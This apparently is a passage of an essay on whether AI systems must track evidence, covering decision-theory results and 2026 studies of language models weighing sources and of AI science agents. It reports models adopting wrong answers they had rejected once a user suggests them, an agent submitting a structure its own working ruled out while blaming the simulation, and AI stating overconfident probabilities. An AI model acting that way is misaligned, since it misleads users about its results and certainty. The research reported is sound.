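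Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a general version of this. Even an agent that always makes the best bet at even odds may not reveal the probabilities behind its choices, because each choice shows only which side of 50% it is on. More varied choices reveal more. Suppose the agent has to choose many times between betting on an event and entering a lottery, and the chance of winning the lottery is different each time. An agent that does well on average must then switch from the event to the lottery at nearly the right point. If there are K evenly spaced lotteries and the agent falls short of the best possible result by an average fraction δ, the average squared error of the probabilities implied by its choices is at most

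2δ + 1/(4K²)

With 20 lotteries and a shortfall of 0.1%, the typical error is no more than about 5 percentage points.

A capable agent that faces choices at many different odds, as an insurer or investor does, must act on roughly the right probabilities. But the probabilities it states may still be poorly calibrated. If its training rewarded it for sounding confident, an AI might bet well and still tell its users that it is 99% sure of everything.

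### What evidence is worth before it arrives

Capable agents also choose what to find out. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had raised the same puzzle in 1931. Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. But the back of the card is marked, and only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Each probability is correct given its evidence, but 1/5, which takes the mark into account, seems better.

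I. J. Good gave the best-known answer in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that several people had reached similar results before him, including Hosiasson herself and Frank Ramsey, whose unpublished note the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in a Cambridge archive in 1986. Good proved that if evidence is free, an agent can never expect to do worse by looking at it before choosing than by choosing at once. In symbols,

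Σ P(e) × max U(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × U(a | e)

where e is a possible piece of evidence, U(a | e) is the expected utility of action a once the agent has seen e, and "max" picks the best action. On the left, the agent can choose a different action for each piece of evidence. On the right, it must choose one action for all of them. The freedom to choose later can't make it worse off, because it could always take the same action whatever it saw.

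For example, suppose an agent can accept or decline a bet that wins or loses 10 with equal probability. The bet is worth 0 on average. Now suppose the agent can first run a free test that predicts the outcome with 80% accuracy. Half the time the test is favourable, and the bet is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so the agent accepts. Otherwise the bet is worth −6, so the agent declines and gets 0. With the test, the opportunity is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3.

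A test with accuracy c, between 50% and 100%, is worth 10c − 5 to this agent. The agent should therefore pay up to 3 for the 80% test, up to 5 for a perfect one and nothing for one that is no better than a coin toss. A test's value also depends on the bet's payoffs. If the bet won 100 or lost 10, the agent should accept it even after an unfavourable result, since it would still be worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12. The 80% test would then be worthless, because it couldn't change the decision.

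An agent that chooses what to find out must estimate how useful a piece of evidence will be before it has it. Of the arguments from necessity, this one comes closest to showing that an agent needs a concept of evidence, because the estimate depends on how reliable the source is. But an animal that sniffs its food before eating gets much of the same benefit from instinct.

Good's theorem also has exceptions. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would rather not learn who the murderer is before choosing, even for free, because that would spoil the novel. Pruss (2026) points out that an experiment can change what is at stake, as when someone starts a car to test it and uses some of the petrol. Wheeler describes the Bayesian lore that such cases aren't real exceptions, because the learning has a hidden downside.

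Another of Schwarz's examples is harder to describe that way. A psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she expects you to choose, and she is good at predicting this. Someone offers you a note that names the box with the dollar, and you are 90% sure that the note is right. If you don't read it, you will probably get the dollar. If you do, you will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. Someone who accepts the lore could reply that reading the note has the drawback of making you less predictable. Such cases could be common for AI systems, since developers can run copies of them to see what they will do.

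The theorem also assumes that the agent will use the evidence properly. In Pennsylvania, three facts from the files predicted parole failure and the interviewers' own ratings did not, so the interviewers might have done better without their interviews. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to agents that are not certain what they have observed. But *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that it fails for agents whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities.

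Evidence could harm such an agent. Suppose it knows that a fair coin has landed but hasn't seen the result, and it has no idea whether some unrelated claim is true. It then learns that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Its probability for heads was 50% but is now as vague as its opinion about the claim, so it might refuse a bet on heads that it was right to accept before.

### Agents that contain a model of the world

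Good's theorem assumes that the agent already has probabilities and updates them correctly, while more recent theorems assume only that it succeeds at its tasks. The recent theorems bear on an old dispute in robotics about whether an intelligent robot needs to represent the world at all. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it could simply react to what it sensed, because the world is its own best model.

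Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does nearly as well as any agent could at the multi-step goals it is given, someone could work out a world model from its choices alone. A world model here is a set of approximately correct probabilities for what will happen next, given the present state of the world and the agent's action.

The proof uses goals that make the agent commit to a prediction before it acts. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent will pull it 100 times. The agent must first choose between two buttons. If it presses one, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it presses the other, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent agent will choose "more than k" if k is 20 and "at most k" if k is 95, and it will switch somewhere near 70. An observer can estimate the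 70% by setting the goal with every value of k and noting where the agent switches, without looking inside the agent.

If P is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals and δ is the largest fraction by which the agent falls short of the best possible success rate, the error of the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For goals with 101 steps, a shortfall of 10% and a true probability of 70%, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. This bound shrinks as the goals get longer. But for an event with a probability of 0.1%, the bound is nearly 0.5 points, several times the probability, so a very capable agent could know almost nothing about rare events.

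The agent "contains" a model only in the weak sense that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. No part of the agent need correspond to it. In Yetman's test, described earlier, a state counts as a representation only if the system uses it to produce its behaviour. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or make any claim about what the agent knows.

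Still, the result isn't trivial, because the new theorem recovers the actual probabilities of the world from an agent's choices. That would be impossible if the agent always did the same thing or acted at random. People often cite an older result, the "good regulator theorem", as proof that every good controller must model what it controls, but even an agent that always does the same thing counts as a model under that theorem. Theorems about rational preferences can assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random.

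Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the world models recovered from them were still accurate on average.

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step, because an agent can be perfect at one-step goals without the probabilities being inferable from its choices. The theorem also assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions and shows that the result also holds for less general agents.

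Agents that can cope with a changing world also need to know what causes what. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied decisions that don't affect the world, such as predictions. For example, an agent can predict lung cancer from yellow fingers because smoking causes both. If people start washing the stains off, the prediction fails, even though smoking still causes cancer. If an agent makes the best decision after every such change, then in almost every case someone could reconstruct the true network of causes and effects from its choices. If its decisions are only nearly the best, the reconstruction is approximate and may omit weak causes.

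This condition is demanding because the agent must adapt to a very large set of changes, including changes to things it can't observe. The learned weather models that underestimated record heat don't meet it. In the idealised case, the agent is also told what has changed, whereas real agents usually have to work that out from evidence.

Neither theorem proves that the agent got its model from evidence. A robot would satisfy the first if its builder had typed in the correct probabilities, even if it never learned anything afterwards. Richens and colleagues say that such agents must have "learned" their models, which is reasonable for AI systems that start with random weights, but that learning happens during training. An agent could respond to a great deal of evidence then and be unable to respond to any more afterwards.

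Nayebi's theorem about memory deals with this better, because it concerns agents that can't see everything they need to know. Suppose two patients have the same symptoms today, but one tested positive yesterday and the other negative. The first has a 90% chance of being ill and the second a 10% chance. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must treat them alike. If it bets on illness with probability q, its average chance of being right is

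½[0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)] + ½[0.1q + 0.9(1 − q)] = 0.5

whatever q is. An agent that remembered the test could be right 90% of the time. The forgetful agent therefore falls 44% short, and no amount of cleverness elsewhere can make up for it. Among the arguments from necessity, this is the most direct proof that a capable agent must respond to evidence, and in the right direction.

Nayebi stresses that what an agent must remember depends on its tasks. If no decision ever depended on yesterday's test, the agent could forget it and perform just as well. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that a useful model need only capture what matters for its purpose. The theorem requires only that the two histories leave some difference in the agent's memory, not that the agent store the test result as a separate item.

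### Beliefs for an agent that cannot work everything out

Even a superhuman AI would have limited time and computing power, which most of these arguments ignore. The rules of probability, in their usual form, require a person to be certain of every logical truth, including those nobody has proved. For example, someone who is 10% confident that a distant digit of π is a 7 is open to a Dutch book, because the claim is either necessarily true or necessarily false. But 10% confidence is reasonable until she calculates the digit.

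*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that such a person can meet. It treats an agent's beliefs as prices on a stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means that the agent is 50% confident. The prices change from day to day as the agent proves more statements. The agent meets the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. Traders can use only strategies that a computer can work out reasonably quickly.

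This is a less strict version of the betting argument. The agent may lose some money, but it may not keep making a mistake that a simple strategy could exploit. Suppose that every day the agent sells a share that pays $1 if another distant digit of π is a 7, and always charges 5 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who keeps buying will make an average of 5 cents a share, and the total profit will grow without limit. To meet the standard, the agent must eventually raise its price to about 10 cents for digits it hasn't had time to calculate.

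Proofs and finished calculations are the evidence here. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets the standard and prove that it learns to predict patterns among mathematical statements, often long before it could check them individually. It also comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs. A later paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), adds that such an agent comes to strongly trust its own reasoning. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that the agent can also give sensible probabilities to statements that nobody could ever prove or disprove, and that the probabilities of a statement and its denial still add up to 1.

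The guarantee covers only the long run, so an agent could meet the standard and still hold foolish opinions for a very long time. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and nobody has shown that every capable agent must meet this standard. But the result does show that an agent can have good beliefs without being a perfect Bayesian. The small departures from Bayes' rule that researchers have found in language models therefore don't prove that those models handle evidence badly.

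### Does any of this require a concept of evidence?

These arguments establish that an agent must behave as if it tracked evidence, at least where evidence makes a difference to its goals, but this doesn't require a concept of evidence. For example, a program that detects credit card fraud raises its estimate of the probability of fraud when someone uses the same card in two countries within an hour. Its probabilities are accurate enough for the bank to use in many different decisions. The program responds to evidence as well as its job requires, but it may be unable to consider whether the terminal that reported one of the purchases was faulty.

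Wider tasks also require an agent to consider where its evidence came from. Suppose positive test results can come from either of two laboratories, one that is right nine times in ten and one that has mixed up its labels and is wrong nine times in ten. The same result then calls for opposite bets depending on which laboratory sent it. Nayebi's calculation applies again, so an agent that ignores the source can't do better than chance. If nobody tells the agent which laboratory is unreliable, it must also remember how their earlier results turned out. A superhuman AI would face many problems of this kind, so its conclusions would have to depend on the sources of its evidence.

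The theorem does not show how the agent would do this. The agent might have a general idea of reliability that it applies to any source, or it might have thousands of separate habits, one for each laboratory it had dealt with. An observer might see no difference between the two until the agent received a report from an unfamiliar kind of source.

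## Does a system need to know where its evidence came from?

A system that can't detect which of its signals share a source will count the same evidence more than once, and anyone who discovers this can mislead it by repeating a claim. This is the strongest practical reason to think a capable system needs a concept of evidence, or at least the part that deals with sources.

### Counting the same thing twice

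In the earlier example, 100 independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.05 each raised the probability of a disease from 1% to 57%. Now suppose a nurse made only ten observations and the hospital's software copied each into ten places. The odds of disease are then 1.05¹⁰ × 1/99, or about 1.63 to 99, a probability of 1.6%. A system that treats all 100 entries as independent would estimate the risk at about 35 times its correct value.

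Signals don't have to be exact copies to cause this problem. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for k measurements with normally distributed errors, where any two errors have a correlation of ρ. Together the measurements are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 measurements are worth about nine, and a million are worth just under ten. A machine that combines millions of faint signals could therefore lose most of the advantage of having so many to a correlation that nobody would notice between any two of them.

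A system can avoid the mistake without knowing anything about sources if the pattern of copying never changes. A network that trains on the hospital's records will learn to give each copy about a tenth of the weight of a full observation, and its totals will be right. If the hospital then installs software that doesn't make copies, the network will give every observation a tenth of the weight it should. People can also change the pattern on purpose, as they do when they flood the internet with copies of a claim.

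### What a second report is worth

A second report from the same source can still add information, so the obvious remedy of counting each source once can discard useful evidence. If a doctor takes a patient's blood pressure twice with the same cuff, any fault in the cuff affects both readings, but averaging them still reduces the effect of short-term changes in the patient's blood pressure.

Shao and colleagues built a test in which they could calculate exactly how much such reports add. The models had to give the probability that the answer to a question was yes. Two sources made three reports each, and each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly the errors in reports from the same source were correlated. The table shows what three reports of "yes" from one source are worth, and the probability they justify if yes and no were equally likely beforehand.

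| Correlation within a source | Worth in independent reports | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

The prompt gave every number the calculation needed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which could reason briefly before answering, came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning mode off, treated three reports that were bound to match as worth 2.9 independent ones. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, gave the reports too little weight and often repeated the starting probability.

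When the researchers told the models to count only the first report from each source, the two best models followed the instruction exactly, and their answers got worse whenever the later reports carried information. The same instruction improved Haiku's answers when the reports were certain to match and worsened them when the reports were independent. Applying one rule to every case is therefore a poor substitute for judging how the reports arose.

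Real reports seldom include a correlation. In a follow-up test, the prompt described the dependence only in words, and Opus matched the exact probability in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Both had matched it in all 998 when they had the numbers. The drop indicates how much of the original success depended on complete information. It isn't evidence of bad reasoning, because nobody could reliably match the exact probability without those numbers.

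### Many records, one source

Language models often answer questions from documents that a search engine has found, and those documents may disagree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 openly available models on pairs of tables that contradicted each other about a fictional person, building or event. Each table had a named source. Most of the models favoured governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

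This preference reversed when the researchers showed the models a social media user's table twice. All the models then sided with the user's table against the government's, and their preferences moved by an average of 30 percentage points. Showing two tables from two different users had a similar effect, at 34 points, but putting both users' names above a single table had an effect of only 6 points. The models were evidently responding to seeing the table twice, and hardly at all to a second person's agreement.

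The way a program splits documents can have a similar effect. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, report 104,402 trials on six fairly small models. In the main experiment, they presented 160 words from one source as either one record or four, without changing the words or their order. Splitting the text raised the probability the models gave to the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

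Part of the effect came from the extra labels and punctuation that four records need. When both conditions had the same number of slots, the same labels and the same length, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, though all 16 still went in the expected direction. But when four records retold a single advertising brief in different styles, splitting them up increased their influence on three models by 10 to 27 points and reduced it by 4 points on a fourth, Mistral-7B. The order of the records also made a large difference.

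A more capable system could often work out that such records have a common source. A program that compared the meaning of sentences grouped the advertising records correctly, while programs that looked for matching text missed all of them. But Liu and colleagues prove that no system can always do this from text alone. For example, two customers might each test a kettle and post a review, or one of the manufacturer's employees might write the same two reviews. Any fixed rule that uses only the text must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. A rule that is always right can exist only if identical text never comes from different arrangements of sources. Greater intelligence can't overcome this limit, because the missing information isn't in the text.

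Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that nine models accepted wrong answers to arithmetic problems more often from a software tool than from a user. A user could make a model more likely to accept an answer by writing "my calculator showed" instead of "I believe the answer is". Kawada and Kellis recommend that the real tool mark its messages with a tag computed using a secret key. Someone without the key can't forge the tag, but software outside the model has to check it.

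A system that can't be sure whether two pieces of evidence share a source can still allow for the possibility. Suppose two reviewers are each right about kettles 80% of the time, and both say this one is good. If they are independent, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.64/0.04, or 16. If the second copied the first, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If there is a 50% chance of copying, whether or not the kettle is good, the ratio is 0.72/0.12, or 6, which is less than half the ratio for independent reviews. To get this right, a system needs some idea of how often such reviews share a source, which depends on facts about reviewers and their motives that may not appear in the reviews.

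### Recognising the better source and ignoring it

A system may identify the more reliable source and still not rely on it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measures these two abilities separately in 13 models, using 500 scenarios the researchers wrote. In one set, two sources disagree about a fact. One has been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which answer to accept. They then swapped the two records and asked again.

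If past accuracy is a good guide, the evidence favours the better source by 7 to 1, because the other source is right half the time. Someone who wants the most probable answer should always side with the better source, so swapping the sources' records should reverse the choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points. The table compares six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Its last column shows the effect of instead changing whether the reports came from separate observations or a single shared one.

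| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of exchanging records (points) | Effect of separate observations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0.4 |

All six models could identify the better source, but this never changed Qwen3.8-27B's choice and always changed GPT-6 Sol's. Independence affected GPT-5.4's choices much more than track records did. GPT-6 Sol's choices appear unaffected by independence in these problems, but they shifted by 42 points in a simpler comparison that varied whether two speakers passed on one observation or two. A model's sensitivity to one aspect of a source in one kind of problem therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will treat sources in general.

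The researchers then tried to close the gap in three Qwen models. Restating the relevant facts in prose just before the decision raised the effect of exchanging track records from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B, and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Sorting the same facts by source in a ledger made no clear further difference to this effect. Adding a general principle for weighing evidence, which didn't mention the answer, raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. The facts had been in the prompt all along, so the larger models mainly needed instructions for using them. None of these additions made the smallest model, with 9 billion parameters, use track records, but the principle did make it more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins.

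Some models accept advice from sources that the prompt describes as worthless. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small models multiple-choice questions along with the opinion of a professor, a friend or a dog. The friend and the dog had almost the same influence, and the professor had slightly more. In a further test, the prompt stated how often the source was right. With four options, a source that is right with probability r should multiply the odds of the answer it suggests by

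3r / (1 − r)

At 25% the source is only guessing, so its advice should change nothing. At 0% its advice should rule the suggested answer out.

Both of the models in this test, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, became more confident of the suggested answer on average even when the stated accuracy was 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds by 361, but it multiplied them by about 4 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds by about half. The models did become less confident of an answer when a professor told them it was wrong, but they apparently didn't treat a recommendation from a bad enough source as evidence against the answer. Guo and colleagues ran each question hundreds of times, which was too expensive with large models, so the strongest models may not behave this way.

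Kawada and Kellis found a more striking version of the problem in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used logic puzzles in which a set of true-or-false values must satisfy a list of conditions, so a proposed solution is easy to check even if finding one is hard. When asked to check proposals that broke at least one condition, and allowed to write out their working, 11 of the 12 models rejected at least 90% of the proposals. When a user or a tool suggested the same proposals, every model adopted at least 93% of those it had rejected, and Qwen3-32B, which had rejected all the faulty proposals, adopted all of them.

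One likely reason is that the models rarely checked anything unless asked. In related science problems, 10 of the 12 typically used at most 33 of the 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) available for working through the problem. Gemma-4-31B was an exception, and it adopted wrong answers 45% of the time when it used the fewest tokens and 21% when it used the most.

A source may also share the mistakes of the system it advises. When a wrong answer was the mistake Gemma-4-31B itself made most often, the model accepted it 65% of the time, compared with 6% for similar wrong answers. A model can reasonably give more credence to an answer that already seemed likely if the source is independent. But Shao and colleagues point out that large language models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them. A model that asks another model for a second opinion may therefore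 get an answer that repeats its own mistake. To allow for this, it would have to treat its own judgment as one more source.

### A missing concept or an untaught pattern?

These failures could mean that current models lack part of the concept of evidence. They can call the right source "reliable", but someone who understood the word would also see reliability as a reason to prefer that source's reports. Similarly, someone who found a mistake in a solution would see the mistake as a reason not to use the solution.

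However, people make similar mistakes. Schuster and colleagues compare the models' response to repetition with the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable if they have heard it before. Psychologists and economists have also found that people neglect correlations between their sources. We usually conclude that such people sometimes fail to apply their concept of evidence, not that they lack one.

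The other interpretation is that information about sources is one more pattern that training can teach. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tried to teach it to two small models. Their prompts stated which reports contained a new observation and which only passed on an earlier one. Training on correct probabilities alone didn't work well, because eight retellings of the same observation still shifted the models' odds by a factor of about three. The researchers then added training on matched sets of prompts. This training penalised a model if its answer changed when a report added nothing new, or if the effect of a new observation depended on how often someone had repeated the old one.

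With this training, eight retellings shifted the odds by a factor of only about 1.1. The models' response to new observations also became more accurate, with errors 41% to 44% smaller, so the training had not just made them less responsive to evidence in general. When a report's author and content stayed the same and only its origin changed, models with ordinary training made almost none of the distinction they should have made between a copy and a new observation, while those with the extra training made over three quarters of it.

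Schuster and colleagues also had some success by training a small model to give the same answer with and without repetition, and adding a prompt about credibility. The combination reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the model's original preference between sources. Their training examples involved only newspapers and private individuals, but the improvement carried over to governments and social media users. Huang and colleagues' models also handled unfamiliar subjects, new source names and longer chains of retelling. If the models had learned a separate habit for each source, their training would not have carried over so well.

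The second interpretation fits the evidence better. Models of broadly the same kind range from ignoring a source's record completely to relying on it completely, so nothing about neural networks in general prevents them from using it. The best models accounted for dependence between reports almost perfectly when they had information about how the reports arose. But the two interpretations conflict less than they seem to, because people also have to learn how to judge sources, and what they learn still counts as a concept.

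Most of the successes are also limited because the researchers told the models where the reports came from. Huang and colleagues treat identifying the sources as a separate problem. A harder test would hide the connection between the reports. For example, two weather stations might agree about a record temperature, while an entry in a maintenance log, in a folder nobody had mentioned, showed that both now took their readings from the same sensor. A system with a working concept of evidence should think to look for such a connection before relying on the agreement.

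### Would perfect handling of sources be enough?

Huang and colleagues also wrote a simple calculator that reads their standard prompts and works out the correct probability every time, accounting for the source and independence of each report. But it hardly has a concept of evidence, so perfect scores on a fixed type of problem aren't enough to show that a system has one. The calculator can't allow for a report that is labelled independent but is really a copy, and it can't handle any kind of source that its programmers left out.

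A hypothetical system that did equally well everywhere would notice, without prompting, that two laboratories had stored their samples in the same faulty freezer. It would work out how far to discount their agreement, and it would apply the same scrutiny to its own memory and earlier conclusions. If having the concept of evidence means being able to represent something as evidence and judge its quality, source and independence, it's hard to see what this system would lack.

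A system that judges sources well might still be relying on millions of unrelated habits rather than a general idea of reliability. This becomes less plausible the more unfamiliar the sources are, since training couldn't have prepared a separate habit for each of them. Behaviour alone can't rule it out completely, but researchers can also examine the system's internal states. If the system has a general idea of reliability, altering the state that represents it should change how much the system trusts many different sources.

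In a related experiment on a narrower question, Kawada and Kellis could read from a Llama model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid, but changing that activity had almost no effect on the answer the model gave. In a Gemma model, changing the corresponding activity did change the answer. Yetman counts information as a representation only if the system uses it. By that test, the Llama model contained information about whether the answer was valid but did not represent it. Any search for the concept of evidence inside a network would have to apply the same test, because a system could carry accurate information about all its sources without using it to draw conclusions.

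## Do AI systems that do scientific research follow the evidence?

Scientists are more explicit about evidence than almost anyone. They state a hypothesis, work out what would count against it, run the test and publish the result for others to check. AI agents (language models that can run programs and use other tools) now carry out whole investigations by themselves. If they succeed without following the evidence, following it may be less necessary than it seems.

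### What agents do with their results

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks were routine workflows, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents and watching for colour changes, or working out the structure of an unknown molecule from its spectra. The best agents got near-perfect scores on some routine tasks, but none reached 60% on the hardest versions of the ion and molecule tasks.

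The researchers also studied 626 traces, the written records of what an agent did and why. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in each trace as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgment, update or commitment (settling on an answer). Claude then drew arrows between the steps, for example from a test to the evidence it produced and from that evidence to a judgment. Evidence with no arrow leading from it counted as ignored.

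By this measure, agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces. In 53%, they stated a hypothesis and never tested it. They revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence in only 26%, and used more than one independent test to check the same hypothesis in 7%.

In one run, an agent obtained a list of 20 candidate structures for its molecule, including the right one, and then guessed at structures without consulting the list. In another, the agent proposed isopropyl ester, which should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" and then submitted isopropyl ester as its final answer, blaming the mismatch on errors in the simulation.

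Agents ignored evidence more often in routine workflows (82% of traces) than in hypothesis-driven tasks (60%), although they performed best on the workflows. An agent that follows a reliable recipe can succeed without looking closely at every result. The measure may also exaggerate how often agents ignored evidence in workflows, because it counted every tool response as evidence, which could include a message confirming that a file was saved.

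Comparing the models gives another reason for caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer of the three, ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 35%. A trace counts as ignoring evidence if even one result goes unused, and Claude tended to use its tools more, which gave it more results to overlook. An agent that overlooks one result in ten will ignore at least one in 41% of traces with five results and in 88% of traces with 20. How often a model revises its view after contrary evidence is a better guide to the quality of its reasoning, and Claude did this most often, at 41%, compared with 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B.

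### Starting from someone else's good work

Ríos-García and colleagues then gave agents part of a trace from an earlier successful run to continue. In a routine machine-learning task, the first one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. In the ion, molecule and chemical-synthesis tasks, agents improved only when they received all but the last one or two steps, which left them little reasoning to do. Giving agents the late steps of a failed run reduced their success rate on the ion and molecule tasks to 12% or less, so they rarely recovered from mistakes in the trace.

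Changing the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, made hardly any difference either. The researchers conclude that developers will have to train models to reason better. But the experiment with earlier traces measured success, so it doesn't show directly whether agents given good traces used evidence better.

### Can a trace show what an agent relied on?

The three models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and an AI, Claude, did the labelling. Three experts reviewed 25 of the traces and accepted 95.7% of Claude's labels. Their review supports the links that Claude drew, but the count of ignored evidence depends on whether it missed any. Claude was told to leave out any link it was unsure of, and it saw only 20 messages at a time, so a result that the agent used much later could be counted as ignored. The paper also gives inconsistent rates of revision after contrary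 evidence. A passage in its appendix gives 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, while its table gives 41% and 21%.

Human scientists also overlook results, but Ríos-García and colleagues report no comparable figures for them. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that agents do not reliably ask what the evidence would look like if their hypothesis were wrong, but concedes that untrained people don't either. The paper cites the study by Ríos-García and colleagues and shares two authors with it, so it isn't independent support for the claim about agents.

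An AI agent's written reasoning may not show what led to its answer. The agent could rely on a result it never mentions, or discuss one that didn't affect its answer.

### Changing the data

Zhang and Li (2026) get around this difficulty in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by editing the data and running the agent again. One question was which of four genes researchers had used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The agent received a file recording how active each gene was in each cell. The file supported the correct answer, PECAM1.

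Zhang and Li made three altered versions of the file. In the first, they shuffled the rows and columns and renamed the cells, which left the evidence intact. In the second, they deleted PECAM1, which removed the evidence. In the third, they swapped the values for PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, so that the file supported PAX7 instead.

When the evidence was intact, the agents chose PECAM1 in all 16 runs. When the gene was missing from the data, they still chose it in all 16, though in three runs they reported that the data couldn't settle the question. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and chose it as "the only option left". When the values were swapped, the agents switched to PAX7 in five runs and kept PECAM1 in 11. On the benchmark the question came from, those 11 runs would have earned full marks and the other five none.

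Zhang and Li did the same with 18 questions about single-cell data. The Claude agents answered 95% correctly with the original files and 83% with no data. A stricter measure counted a correct answer only if the agent also changed its answer or reported the gap when the data were withdrawn, and followed the reversal. On this measure, the Claude agents scored 41% and two GPT-5.6 agents scored 33% and 35%. Shuffling changed the agents' answers no more often than rerunning the agents did, so the edits themselves didn't confuse them.

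The multiple-choice format caused part of the failure. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs where the evidence had been withdrawn and in none where it was intact.

They also prove that nobody can tell from a single run whether its answer came from the data. Any trace that ends in the answer PECAM1, however careful its analysis looks, could have been produced from the original file by either of two agents. One would switch to PAX7 if the values were swapped, and the other would not. Only the first agent's answer depends on the evidence, but a judge who sees only the original run cannot tell the two agents apart, so she must give them the same mark.

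The proof applies equally to a human scientist's notebook. It leaves open whether someone could tell the two agents apart by examining their internal workings, but the only other way is to change the evidence and see how each one responds. This directly tests whether a system responds to evidence. The test doesn't depend on whether the agent stores its evidence as separate items or spread across millions of weights, so researchers could use it on a simple formula, a weather model or a person.

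### When prior knowledge should win

An agent may be right to ignore a data file. Suppose it thinks the odds are 10,000 to 1 that PECAM1, rather than PAX7, marks endothelial cells, and sees a one-in-1,000 chance that someone has swapped the two genes in the file. If the file favours PAX7, that result is about 1,000 times more probable if PAX7 is the true marker. This reduces the odds to 10 to 1, which still favours PECAM1. The agent should keep its answer but lower its confidence from 99.99% to about 91%.

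Some of the agents reasoned roughly like this. In one reversed file, RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells, appeared to be most active in cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered rods, explaining that it was relying on known biology. A biologist might well have done the same. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) includes an instruction telling a model to trust its prior knowledge "when it is more convincing" than the evidence. This is sensible advice, but the model still has to judge how convincing its prior knowledge and the evidence are.

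Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the tasks with meaningless codes to find out how much prior knowledge mattered. The table gives the results for the Claude agents.

| | Real gene names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct with no data | 87% | 27% |
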